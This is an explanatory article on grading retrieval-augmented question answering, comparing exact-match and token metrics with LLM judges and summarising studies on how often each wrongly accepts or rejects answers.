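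The retrieval-augmented generation track of TREC, the evaluation series whose 1999 question-answering round supplied Qaviar's test data, grades long answers against a list of *nuggets*. A nugget is one fact that a good answer to the question should contain, and the list marks each as "vital" or merely "okay". For every nugget, an assessor or a model decides whether the answer supports it fully, partly or not at all. The track reports scores that differ only in how they treat partial support:

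score with partial credit = (full + 0.5 × partial) ÷ nuggets

strict score = full ÷ nuggets

Here "full" and "partial" are the numbers of nuggets with full and partial support. If a question has four vital nuggets and an answer fully supports two, partly supports one and leaves out the last, it scores 0.625 with partial credit and 0.50 on the strict version. The strict score still accepts any wording and gives credit for covering half the list. It is all-or-nothing only for each fact, so "strict" in a metric's name may mean something much narrower than string matching. Both scores measure recall, so adding ten irrelevant sentences to an answer, or a false one that touches no nugget, doesn't change its score. Ragas' F1 falls with every statement that the reference lacks, which is why E scores lower there than it would on a nugget list containing only "the limit is 50 MB".

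### The prompt sets the tolerance

With a strict metric, the rule is in the code. With an LLM judge, much of the rule is in the prompt, and published prompts differ on precisely the answers that retrieval systems tend to give. The table compares four of them:

| Prompt | Extra detail | Several answers, one of them right | Vague answer | Doubtful case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | accept | accept if the list is short | reject unless it contains the reference or an equivalent | accept if the reference appears in the answer |
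| *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* | accept unless it changes or contradicts the answer | reject if the answer doesn't choose | reject unless it clearly gives the reference | no rule |
| Zhang and colleagues | accept unless it conflicts with the reference | no rule | lower the score | no rule |
| Yan and colleagues | accept | no rule | accept if it touches on the same topic or date | be generous |

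All four accept some extra detail, so each would pass candidate B, but they differ on answers that hedge. The answer "50 MB or 200 MB" is correct under the prompt of Ross and colleagues, because the reference appears in a short list, but incorrect under the prompt in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, because it gives two answers to the same question without choosing one. If one in ten of a system's answers had this form, its score could differ by ten percentage points between the two prompts, even with the same answers, references and judge model.

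Candidate E is harder to grade because it attaches each figure to a plan. E clearly passes under Ross and colleagues' prompt, because it includes the reference along with other information. Under the other prompt, E passes if the judge treats the paid plan's figure as a harmless extra, but fails if the judge treats the two figures as two possible answers. That prompt does tell the judge to grade only the part about the entity in the question when an answer covers several named entities. But "What is the upload limit?" names no plan, so the instruction doesn't settle the matter, and the verdict depends on the model. Under Zhang and colleagues' rubric, E would get full marks if the judge read the second figure as additional information, and less if it read it as a conflict.

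The prompts divide differently on vague answers. "The limit is under 100 MB" is true if the limit is 50 MB, but it is little use to somebody with an 80 MB file. Ross and colleagues' prompt, the more lenient one on lists, rejects this answer because it contains neither the reference nor an equivalent. The prompt in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* rejects it too. Zhang and colleagues' judge would have to lower the score, perhaps to 0.5 or 0.25. Yan and colleagues' prompt would accept the answer because it is about the same topic as the reference. Read literally, that prompt would also accept "500 MB". Their judge, GPT-4o mini, may well have been stricter than its prompt required, but nothing in the prompt ruled out accepting such answers, and some of their 81.0% may be answers of this kind.

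A prompt that looks careless may suit the evaluation it came from. Ross and colleagues asked for the shortest correct answer and cut the output off at 64 tokens, which left little room to list every possibility. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, the systems talk with a simulated user over several turns and could easily avoid committing to one answer. One of the evaluation's two safeguards against this is a separate model that sorts the replies before scoring. It labels replies that branch into several cases "hedge", and these don't count as attempts to answer. Yan and colleagues took their generous approach from earlier work on agents with memory, where reference answers are often dates, which can be written in many forms. Copying one of these prompts into a different evaluation also copies its assumptions about how the answers will look.

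A judge's instructions can also conflict. In their prompt, Ross and colleagues tell the judge to mark contradictions incorrect but, in case of doubt, to mark an answer correct if the reference appears in it. Candidate F, "The limit is not 50 MB", contradicts the reference but contains "50 MB". A capable judge will probably treat F as a clear contradiction, so the second instruction won't apply. But the two instructions can conflict when a longer answer states the limit in one sentence and qualifies it in the next.

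## Correct answers that strict matching rejects

Strict matching gives rejected correct answers the same score as wrong ones, so people have to read the answers to tell them apart. Kamalloo and colleagues did this in 2023 and sorted the rejected correct answers by cause. The models they tested are now old, but the causes have not changed much.

### People against exact match

The study used 301 questions drawn at random from the Natural Questions test set and collected answers from twelve systems. Ten of these retrieved passages from Wikipedia. The other two were versions of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, which answered only from what it had learned in training. The "zero-shot" version was given only the question, while the "few-shot" version was also given 64 example questions with their answers. The twelve systems gave 1,490 distinct answers.

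Two of the researchers graded every answer. They could use a search engine, and they did not know which system had written an answer or whether it was the reference. They disagreed on 202 answers (13.6%), mostly where the question was ambiguous, asked for a list or had an answer that changes over time, and a third person settled those. Four of the twelve systems scored as follows, in percent:

| System | Exact match | Token F1 | InstructGPT as judge | GPT-4 as judge | People |
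|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6 | 27.5 | 77.1 | 68.8 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9 | 50.5 | 67.8 | 68.8 | 75.8 |
| DPR (copies a span from a passage) | 45.9 | 52.3 | 55.1 | 56.5 | 58.8 |
| EMDR² (writes an answer from passages) | 53.2 | 62.6 | 68.4 | 68.4 | 73.1 |

People scored all twelve systems higher than exact match did, by 24 points on average. The gap was largest for zero-shot InstructGPT, which tended to write long statements, and smallest for DPR, which copies its answers as SQuAD's systems did. The nine other retrieval systems gained between 15 and 22 points, so exact match rejected many correct answers even from systems built for short-answer questions.

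Exact match also ranked the systems differently from people. Kendall's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings order every pair of systems the same way and −1 when they order every pair the opposite way. The correlation with people's ranking was 0.23 for exact match, 0.37 for token F1, 0.75 for the InstructGPT judge and 0.79 for GPT-4. Ignoring ties, exact match agreed with people on about six pairs in ten, not much better than chance, while the InstructGPT judge agreed on nearly nine in ten.

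### Why exact match rejected them

People accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected, a third of all the answers they graded. Kamalloo and colleagues sorted them into classes and checked which ones the model judges accepted:

| Why the answer did not match | Share | Example | Model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning in other words | 50.3% | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar" | accepted most |
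| List question | 20.6% | "the United States Postal Service" as an example of a US government monopoly, missing from the references | rejected about half |
| Different level of detail | 15.0% | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" for when the US flag gained its 50th star | accepted most |
| Ambiguous question or wrong reference | about 14% | "Mestizos" as Mexico's largest ethnic group, where the reference was "K'iche" | rejected nearly all |

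Half of the rejected answers therefore differed from the reference only in wording, often trivially. Most commonly, they added or dropped a minor word, as with "citizens" and "ordinary citizens". Others put the reference into a sentence, like candidate B in the upload limit example, or used another form of a name. Normalisation itself caused some of the mismatches. For example, deleting the hyphen turns "s-block" into "sblock", which no longer matches "s block".

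The paper also has a class for numbers that are equal or nearly equal, such as "3.97 degrees" and "about 3.99 degrees". The four shares in the table already add up to 99.9%, so this class must be very small or overlap with another.

The label "list question" is slightly misleading, because the class includes questions that ask for two facts at once. One question asked when the Canadian Pacific Railway was started and finished. A system answered "Started in 1881 and finished in 1885", which differs only in wording from the reference, "between 1881 and 1885". In many other cases, the reference didn't contain every acceptable answer. For example, one question asked for the strict nature reserves in the Philippines, and the six in the reference were far from a complete list.

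The count of 493 also depends on how lenient the graders were. They accepted both "Camping World Stadium" and "Orlando, Florida" as the place where the Citrus Bowl is held. The city is enough for someone buying a ticket but not for someone who needs directions. Graders who required as much detail as the reference answer would have found fewer false rejections.

### What the judges repaired

The model judges received the question, the reference and the candidate answer in a four-line prompt that ended by asking whether the candidate was correct. Of the 493 correct answers that exact match had missed, InstructGPT rejected 149 and GPT-4 rejected 137, so each accepted about 70%. BEM, an answer-equivalence model, rejected 217.

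Both language models still rejected at least half of the list answers, and these rejections made up more than 10% of the 493 answers. On ambiguous questions and wrong references, they did almost as badly as exact match. Those two classes probably account for about three quarters of the 149 answers that the InstructGPT judge still rejected. This makes sense because a judge can recognise that two phrases mean the same thing, but it can't tell from the reference "Peking" that "Jicheng" was also a name for Beijing. It would need to have learned this already and override the reference, and judges that do so create other problems.

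The InstructGPT judge also accepted some wrong answers. People rejected 86 of zero-shot InstructGPT's answers, and 47 of those contained claims that no evidence supported. The judge accepted 30 of the 47, while BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9. In total, the InstructGPT judge accepted 232 of this system's answers (77.1%), 17 more than people did. Since at least 30 of the 232 were wrong, the judge must also have rejected at least 13 correct answers. These errors partly cancel out in the judge's score, which makes it look closer to people's than its individual verdicts were.

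### How seldom a rule accepts a wrong answer

Kamalloo's study concentrates on correct answers that matching rejects, and a larger study from the same year is more useful for wrong answers that matching accepts. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had five systems answer questions from Natural Questions and from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. They graded the answers by hand, about 3,000 per system on Natural Questions and 1,900 on TriviaQA, and named the collection EVOUNA. They scored one system, a retriever with a short-answer generator, by exact match. The other four were language models, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, which searches the web. Because these models wrote long answers, an answer counted as correct if it contained a reference answer.

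The table shows how 100 answers on Natural Questions would divide, for the rule and for a judge based on GPT-3.5:

| | Rule | GPT-3.5 judge | GPT-3.5 judge, without Bing Chat's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | 57.5 | 57.8 | 59.8 |
| Correct, rejected | 14.7 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Wrong, accepted | 1.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Wrong, rejected | 26.8 | 24.5 | 26.7 |

About 98% of the answers that the rule accepted were correct, but so were 35% of those it rejected. A pass was therefore much more reliable than a fail. Containment can accept a wrong answer, such as "The limit is not 50 MB" when the reference is "50 MB", but the systems seldom wrote such answers to factual questions.

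Two of the grading rules made false acceptances look rarer than they were. Graders looked only at the direct answer and ignored mistakes in any explanation after it. The researchers also kept references with factual errors, so an answer that repeated one of those errors counted as correct. The 1.1% figure measures disagreement with people told to follow the reference, so the share of accepted answers that were untrue may be higher.

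The rate of false rejections depended heavily on the questions. The rule rejected 15% to 24% of correct answers on Natural Questions, depending on the system, but only about 10% on TriviaQA, where the quiz questions often ask for a name and leave less room for different wording. Dates are harder to match. For example, the rule rejected "September 8, 2010" because the reference was "8 September 2010".

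The judge did not always reduce false rejections. On Bing Chat's answers, which contained a lot of additional information, GPT-3.5 accepted only 65% of the correct ones, compared with 80% for the rule. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to reason step by step, its agreement with people on these answers rose from 69.5% to 80.4%, still below the rule's 82.3%. Step-by-step reasoning also made GPT-3.5 worse at judging the retrieval system's short answers. Current judges are far more capable than GPT-3.5, but a judge can evidently be a worse choice than a containment check.

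### Whether people side with newer judges

More recent studies can show whether people agree with a judge that accepts an answer a rule rejects. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 questions from four test sets that supply the relevant passages, and dropped 39 because the reference answer was wrong. Eight models answered the rest, and the researchers graded all 1,288 answers. Their grades had a correlation of 0.22 with exact match, 0.40 with token F1 at a pass mark of 0.5, and 0.85 with the best of three judges, Qwen 2.5 72B. If half of the answers were correct, a correlation of 0.85 would mean that the judge and the researchers agreed on about 92% of all the answers.

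The figure for exact match is probably too low. Exact match rejected every sampled answer from Llama 3.1 70B, although the model scored 61% on exact match over more than 1,000 questions from one of the four sets. A random sample would almost certainly have included dozens of matches, so the researchers seem to have graded mainly questions where exact match had failed. The sample is therefore a poor test of exact match overall but a good test of the disputed cases. The Qwen judge's verdicts on Llama's sampled answers still had a correlation of 0.85 with people's.

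Ho and colleagues give an example in which strict matching rejects "93.5%" because the reference answer is "93.5". SQuAD's script would delete the percent sign and accept the answer, so their matching rule was presumably stricter. They also found that model judges did best on numbers and worse on answer types such as job titles, where it is less clear whether two answers are equivalent.

*VersionRAG* also found that its judge did better than a stricter test on a hand-graded sample, but it compared two trained models, so it is weaker evidence about string matching. *CUS-QA* (2025), a set of questions about local knowledge, is more favourable to strict metrics. When scores were averaged for each system, metrics that count shared words or characters correlated above 0.85 with people's scores, probably because so many of the answers were names. For individual answers, model judges did better,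 with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8. A developer who only wants to know which system is better could therefore use a strict metric on questions like these, even if it is wrong about many single answers.

Judges can also reject an answer over a trivial difference in form. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes a German question about a kind of dragon in a fantasy setting. The reference answer was the plural "Westwinddrachen", and the system answered with a full sentence that ended in the singular "Westwinddrache". A human reviewer gave it 4 points and the judge gave it 1, the lowest score. The paper attributes the judge's low score to the sentence around the name, though the missing "n" may have contributed. A containment match would also have rejected the answer.

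Some studies compare a rule only with a judge, so they can't show which is right when the two disagree. Aji and Cohn found similar trends under containment and under a Gemini judge across 20 Indonesian languages, but they question whether the judge is reliable in languages with little training data. Their judge graded from 1 to 5 and they divided the result by 5, so a completely wrong answer still earned 0.2. The judge's score would therefore be higher than the containment score even if containment never rejected a correct answer.

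### Repairs and what they cost

The most direct fix is a longer list of accepted answers. Kamalloo's team expanded the references with every answer that people had accepted, which removed all 493 false rejections. But this took 3,182 judgements, counting the third person's, for 301 questions, or more than ten per question. The expanded references also cover only what those twelve systems wrote, and a new system may word a correct answer differently. Developers can collect variants automatically from a database of names, but Kamalloo and colleagues point out that such databases rarely include numbers or common phrases.

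A regular expression can match many variants of an answer at once. On the TREC questions, regular expressions gave scores 9.9 points below human scores, while exact match on Natural Questions was 24 points below. The patterns explain only part of the smaller gap, because the TREC set's editors had removed ambiguous and outdated questions, which are among the hardest for any metric. Somebody also has to write and test a pattern for every question.

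Pattern matching can fail even when the answer is just a letter or a number. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a report on a language model, checks a pattern-based extractor and a model judge against 1,200 human labels on multiple-choice and arithmetic questions, and cites the results as its reason for using the judge.

Another option is to prompt the system for answers that are easier to match. In Kamalloo's study, giving InstructGPT 64 examples of short answers raised its exact match score from 12.6% to 33.9%. The gap between exact match and human grades shrank from 59 points to 42, which is still large. Ross and colleagues asked for the shortest correct answer, and exact match and their judge still differed by 32 points.

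A fixed answer format seems to work better. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, required models to give the result on a line starting with "Exact answer:". Strict labels agreed with two model judges on about 96% of 1,770 outcomes, and on 98.2% of those where the program could find and read the line. Most disagreements came from lines the program couldn't read, and most of the rest from correct answers in another form. Nobody graded these outcomes by hand, so the figures measure agreement between the methods, not accuracy.

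Changing the prompt also changes the system under test. Human evaluators scored few-shot InstructGPT at 75.8% and the zero-shot version at 71.4%, so the examples affected more than the format. A chatbot that writes full sentences to customers may behave differently when it has to answer in three words. In the search runs, Pagadala and colleagues scored only the required line, so a system that found the right answer but did not follow the format got no credit.

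A developer can leave the system alone and have a second model extract the short answer before matching, as Hasson and colleagues did. Their prompt contained the question and the response but not the reference. The extractor had to return only the final answer, or a fixed phrase if the response didn't contain one. The same version of their system had these scores after extraction, in percent:

| Test set | Exact match | Token F1 | GPT-4.1 judge |
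|---|---|---|---|
| ComplexTR (questions about time) | 60.0 | 75.6 | 75.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (facts from several pages) | 59.7 | 73.7 | 86.8 |
| MuSiQue (facts from several pages) | 33.7 | 49.9 | 58.9 |
| Transcripts (US congressional hearings) | 31.0 | 59.4 | 83.5 |

The judge's scores remained 16 to 53 points above exact match on these sets, and the gap was 55 points on the financial filings. Extraction shortens the candidate answer but doesn't change the reference, and the Transcripts references are in natural language, so a bare name or date may not match them. Partial credit or a lenient judge may also explain part of each gap. On Transcripts, a second judge, Gemini 2.5, scored the same answers at 77.5%, six points lower than GPT-4.1 did.

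Extraction adds a model call per answer, and the score can no longer be reproduced without the extractor and its prompt. The extractor can also make mistakes that exact match alone would not. It should return the fixed phrase for "The limit is not 50 MB", but if it returned "50 MB", the wrong answer would become an exact match. If the answer is "50 MB on the free plan, 200 MB on the paid plan", the extractor has to decide whether to keep the second figure, and its choice determines whether the answer passes. A model is then judging the answer, although the published score is called "exact match".

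The last option is to match first and ask a judge only about the answers that fail. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025) used this procedure, and Ho and colleagues recommend it. It prevents a few errors in which the judge rejects an answer that matches a reference. In Kamalloo's study, for example, GPT-4 rejected "Jermaine Jackson" as the singer on "Somebody's Watching Me" even though that name was in the references. Matching first also saves model calls, but how many depends on the system being evaluated. Exact match would have settled 53% of EMDR²'s answers but only 13% of zero-shot InstructGPT's.

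The combined score is never lower than the rule's score, and it includes the false acceptances of both methods. Exact match adds very few false acceptances. A containment rule would accept "The limit is not 50 MB" because it contains "50 MB", and the answer would never reach the judge.

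## Wrong or incomplete answers that judges accept

When exact match fails, a judge has to tell correct answers in other words from wrong answers that resemble the reference. Suppose the file-sharing test set also asks "What are the upload limits on the free plan?", with the reference "50 MB per file and 2 GB per day", and that the service never compresses files. Exact match would rightly reject all five answers below, but a judge might accept any of them:

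| Fault | Answer | Why a judge might accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Partial answer | "50 MB per file" | Everything in it agrees with the reference |
| Missing decisive detail | "50 MB and 2 GB" | Both figures are there, but not what they apply to |
| Near miss | "50 MB per file and 2.5 GB per day" | One figure is slightly off |
| Several answers at once | "50 or 100 MB per file and 2 GB per day" | The right figure is among them |
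| False extra claim | "50 MB per file and 2 GB per day, and the service compresses larger files" | The reference doesn't mention compression |

### Missing details

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) measured how often judges overlook several kinds of error. The researchers had nine models answer 400 quiz questions from TriviaQA and asked each judge for a one-word verdict, "correct" or "incorrect". Three human graders each matched the majority verdict about 98.5% of the time, so most disagreements between a judge and a person were the judge's mistakes.

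The researchers then labelled 900 answers from a weak model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, by type of error. They reported how many wrong answers of each type two of the best judges caught, and the rest are false acceptances. The examples answer a question about the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey, whose reference is "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward VI, Mary I and Elizabeth I":

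| Type of error | Example | GPT-4 Turbo accepted | Llama 3 70B accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | James I in place of Henry VIII | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| Under-specified | "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Too few names | "Henry VII, Edward VI, Mary I and James I" | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Too many names | all five, plus James I | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Other | "I'm sorry but I do not know the answer" | 80.0% | 60.0% |

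The last three types were rare, so their rates are based on few answers. The contrast between the first two is more reliable. To reject a wrong name, a judge only has to detect that it conflicts with the reference. But an under-specified answer doesn't conflict with the reference, so the judge has to assess how much detail the question requires, and these judges usually accepted the answer as detailed enough.

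Some of those acceptances are debatable. Many people would accept "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" in a list of Tudor monarchs, just as Kamalloo's graders accepted "Orlando, Florida" for the name of a stadium. Both judges are also older models, and current ones probably miss fewer details. But a better model still needs instructions on how strict the graders want it to be.

In other cases, the accepted response lacks the main point of the reference answer. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency, with the agency's replies as references. A building there must have its first fire-safety inspection within 60 days of its approval for use. One person asked when a military building should have its first inspection if nobody knew the approval date. The agency replied that the person should ask the Ministry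 of National Defense for the date. The tested model recommended checking the regulations or asking the local fire authorities, and the judge accepted this, although it sends the person to the wrong office.

The human graders rejected the answer, but the paper is inconsistent about why. It describes the answer as too generic in the main discussion and as sound advice in a note beside the example. Even the reference did not make clear whether the answer had to name the ministry.

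### Partial answers

A separate label for incomplete answers should make them easier for a judge to handle. *Climate Finance Bench* (Mankour, Chafai and colleagues, 2025) used one for questions about 33 companies' sustainability reports. Analysts wrote 330 questions, such as whether a company has a plan to cut its emissions and what the plan contains, along with reference answers. A person and the judges graded the same RAG answer to each question as correct, incomplete or incorrect.

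The researchers calculated agreement in two ways. A "soft match" treats "correct" and "incomplete" as the same label, while a "hard match" requires the judge and the person to choose the same one of the three labels:

| Judge | Soft match | Hard match | Answers that only the soft match counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, without the question | 82.4% | 50.0% | 107 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with the question | 84.8% | 54.2% | 101 |
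| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the question | 83.9% | 68.7% | 50 |

The three judges look equally good under the soft match. The first judge's agreement with the person falls by 32 points under the hard match, because on 107 answers one of them chose "correct" and the other chose "incomplete". The drop alone doesn't show which of them was more lenient.

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the judge that the team adopted, the full counts do show it:

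| Person's label | Judge: correct | Judge: incomplete | Judge: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (174) | 120 | 36 | 18 |
| Incomplete (63) | 14 | 24 | 25 |
| Incorrect (93) | 4 | 6 | 83 |

The judge marked 22% of the incomplete answers correct, compared with 4% of the incorrect ones. Incomplete answers made up 14 of the 18 false acceptances.

But the judge was more likely to be too strict than too lenient. It marked 25 of the 63 incomplete answers as incorrect and rated 54 correct answers as less than fully correct. It agreed with the person on only 24 of the incomplete answers (38%), which is not much better than choosing one of the three labels at random. Mankour and colleagues acknowledge that some of the reference answers are subjective, so a second person might also have labeled some answers differently.

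### Near misses and several answers at once

Judges seem to handle wrong numbers fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that their judges did best on numerical answers. But how much error is acceptable depends on what the number stands for, and a version number must match exactly.

*VersionRAG* has many questions about version numbers. One is about when the software library TensorRT-LLM gained a certain feature, and the answer is v1.2.0rc6. The previous version, v1.2.0rc5, differs by one character and is wrong. A system that retrieves pages from several versions can easily give a neighbouring version, and a judge that treats both as early releases of 1.2.0 would accept the error.

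Human graders also differ in how much deviation they tolerate. Mankour and colleagues note that manual grading for FinanceBench, an earlier test on company filings, did not treat small deviations in units as fully incorrect. Mankour's annotators paid close attention to exact values, so the same answer could earn credit in one evaluation of financial documents and fail in the other.

An answer that offers several possibilities is harder to grade than a single wrong figure, because it contains the reference answer. The best judges in Thakur and colleagues' study accepted about one in ten answers that added an extra name to a correct list. The prompt for the model that wrote those answers included five examples of short answers. A RAG system without such examples may repeat every option in its retrieved passages and leave the reader to choose.

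In an example from Chae and colleagues, a person asked whether any part of a vehicle ramp open to the outside air could go without fire detectors. The agency replied that the ramp might qualify as a place where outside air flows in, and recommended checking with the local fire station. The tested system listed eight kinds of exempt place, including bathrooms and rooms with corrosive gas, but did not identify which one applied to the ramp. The judge rejected the answer, but the human graders accepted it because the list contained the right exemption. Chae and colleagues count this as a false rejection, although the judge's verdict is arguably better.

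### Fluent claims that are false

If an answer adds a claim that the reference doesn't mention, a judge that sees only the reference has nothing to compare it with. In Kamalloo's study, the InstructGPT judge accepted 30 of 47 answers with unsupported claims. The problem grows with length because longer answers have more room for such claims.

Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, compared a model judge with human examiners on a professional exam. Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts, have two hours to write a judgment on an unseen case. Three models took the exam with a retrieval system that searched Polish laws and past rulings. The official examining committee graded their judgments, as did GPT-4o, which was given the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis.

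Each cell below gives the committee's mark first and GPT-4o's second:

| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Style and language (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so the committee failed all three texts and the judge passed them comfortably. The committee and the judge agreed fairly closely on the language of the two larger models' texts, but on almost nothing else. The committee found citations of articles that don't exist, real articles applied to the wrong points, and, in GPT-4.1's text, a legal problem that wasn't in the case. The judge, GPT-4o, still gave each text 28 of the 30 points for legal provisions.

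The judge also barely distinguished between the texts, with 5 points between its best and worst scores, compared with 29 for the committee. It ranked Claude 4 Sonnet above GPT-4.1. Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, wrote a draft that the committee considered unintelligible in places.

Fluent writing also misled people at first. Karp and colleagues report that the judgments initially seemed valid even to the committee, and only a closer reading revealed the errors. The study covers just three texts and one judge, and a two-hour legal essay is much harder to grade than an answer about an upload limit. However, a judge could make the same kind of mistake on shorter answers. An invented article number looks like a real one, and the correct analysis doesn't list every article that a writer might invent.

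### Planted wrong answers

Researchers can also test a judge by giving it answers that are wrong by design. Thakur and colleagues invented three systems that answered every question with "Yes", with "Sure", or by repeating the question. They added a fourth, which gave one of the reference answers word for word, to check for false rejections.

Most judges recognised that a reply repeating the question was wrong, but some accepted "Yes" and "Sure". Llama 2 70B accepted a significant number of these replies, even though it agreed with people fairly well on real answers. Thakur and colleagues suggest that a judge given an irrelevant reply may grade the reference answer by mistake and so mark the reply correct. Many judges also rejected some replies that copied the reference answer word for word.

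These planted answers reveal serious failures, but they are much easier to reject than an answer of "2.5 GB" when the correct answer is "2 GB". A judge could pass the test and still be unreliable on near misses.

The study also estimated whether each judge tends to say "correct" or "incorrect" when it errs. It assumes that a judge reaches the right verdict with probability P, and otherwise says "correct" with probability L, for leniency. It follows that:

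share of wrong answers accepted = (1 − P) × L

share of correct answers rejected = (1 − P) × (1 − L)

For GPT-4 Turbo, the estimates were P = 0.87 and L = 0.69, so it would accept 9% of wrong answers and reject 4% of correct ones. Llama 2 70B had P = 0.66 and L = 0.99, so it would accept about a third of wrong answers and reject almost no correct ones. JudgeLM 7B, a small model trained for judging, had P = 0.68 and L = 0.19, so it would accept 6% of wrong answers but reject 26% of correct ones.

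Most of the judges had an L well above 0.5, which Thakur and colleagues interpret as a tendency to be lenient. These estimates are rough because the model reduces each judge to two numbers. When the researchers counted errors directly, the judges whose verdicts were closest to people's made more false rejections than false acceptances.

### The VersionRAG audit

None of these tests shows how much false acceptances add to a RAG system's score. To measure that, someone has to grade a sample of real answers, including ones that seem correct. *VersionRAG* did this for GPT-5.4, a 2026 judge that saw the question, the reference and the answer and replied with 1 or 0.

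The researchers sorted 17,377 answers by whether the judge and the stricter entailment test had accepted them. They drew a sample from each of the four groups, taking more from those where they expected mistakes, and graded 306 answers by hand against references they had verified separately:

| Judge | Entailment test | All answers | Graded by hand | Judge was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accepts | rejects | 4,521 | 166 | 9 (5.4%) |
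| accepts | accepts | 5,283 | 63 | 0 |
| rejects | accepts | 405 | 38 | 22 (57.9%) |
| rejects | rejects | 7,168 | 39 | 1 (2.6%) |

The first row shows what caused the 4,521 disagreements. The researchers graded 166 answers and found 157 correct, so the entailment test had wrongly rejected about 95% of the graded answers.

Since the sample over-represents some groups, the overall error rates have to weight each group by its true size. The judge accepted 9,804 answers and rejected 7,573, which gives:

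wrong among accepted answers = (4,521 ÷ 9,804) × 5.4% + (5,283 ÷ 9,804) × 0% = 2.5%

correct among rejected answers = (405 ÷ 7,573) × 57.9% + (7,168 ÷ 7,573) × 2.6% = 5.5%

The 95% confidence intervals are 0.2% to 4.8% for the first rate and 0.8% to 10.3% for the second. They are wide because a few answers are weighted heavily. The single mistake in the last row accounts for 2.4 of the 5.5 points.

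When the judge rejected an answer that had passed the stricter test (third row), it was wrong more often than right. Those 405 answers are only 5% of the rejections but contain more than half of the estimated false ones, so a developer could find many of the judge's false rejections by rereading a short list. The false acceptances were scattered among the 4,521 answers in the first row, so there is no equally short list for finding them.

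All nine false acceptances came from TG-RAG, a rival to VersionRAG that organises documents by date. The researchers graded 30 accepted answers from TG-RAG and 144 from VersionRAG and its simplified variant, and found no wrong answers among the 144. Nine out of 30 is not TG-RAG's true error rate, because the researchers deliberately included many doubtful answers in the sample.

The first row implies roughly 245 false acceptances among the 17,377 answers. If all of them were TG-RAG's, they would make up about 16% of that system's accepted answers and account for about seven points of its 43% average score. A judge with an overall error rate of 2.5% can therefore have a much higher error rate on one system. This estimate depends on nine answers, so the real effect could be much smaller or larger.

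The researchers were also grading a comparison that their own system won. They graded blind, which removed the most obvious source of bias, and published the individual verdicts.

### Judges that reject too much

In several studies, the judge's main fault was rejecting correct answers. Chae and colleagues had GPT-4o both answer the fire-safety questions and grade the answers, and two of the researchers then graded the answers by hand. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all the answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%. Since 72% of the answers were correct, it rejected 15% of the correct ones.

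The judges in *VersionRAG* and *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* were also slightly harsh overall. The second paper asked German questions about a fictional game world. Its judge, a large Qwen model, rated answers from 1 to 5, and one of the researchers re-rated 50 of them. The two ratings matched exactly on 66% of these answers and were within one point on 90%. In four of the five cases where they differed by more than one point, the judge gave the lowest score to an answer that the researcher had rated 3 or 4.

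The table below puts the four studies on the same scale. It treats ratings of 4 and 5 as correct in the German study, and "incomplete" answers as wrong in the climate study:

| Questions about | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Judge's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software versions | 3.3% | 4.2% | 56.4% | 57.4% |
| Fire-safety rules | 3.2% | 15.0% | 62.1% | 72.0% |
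| German game world | 4.5% (1 of 22) | 21.4% (6 of 28) | 46% | 56% |
| Climate reports | 11.5% | 31.0% | 41.8% | 52.7% |

All four judges gave lower scores than people did, three of them by about ten points. In these evaluations, the judges wrongly accepted some answers but wrongly rejected more, so a judge's score well above exact match can still be too low. The Polish exam and the overlooked detail in quiz answers are strong evidence of the opposite pattern.

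### What makes a judge lenient or harsh

The judges' instructions are part of the explanation. The German judge had to give the lowest score to any answer that appeared to contradict the reference. The fire-safety judge had to check that an answer was "sufficiently comprehensive" compared with the official reply. By contrast, the judge that Yan and colleagues used on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, was told to be generous.

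Judges also differ in how well they follow instructions. Thakur and colleagues tried four prompts, from a bare request to detailed guidelines with examples. The guidelines slightly improved the best judges' agreement with people but reduced the weaker judges' agreement, possibly because small models could not follow so many rules. In the climate study, including the question raised the small Llama judge's hard-match agreement from 50.0% to 54.2%, and switching to a stronger model raised agreement to 68.7%.

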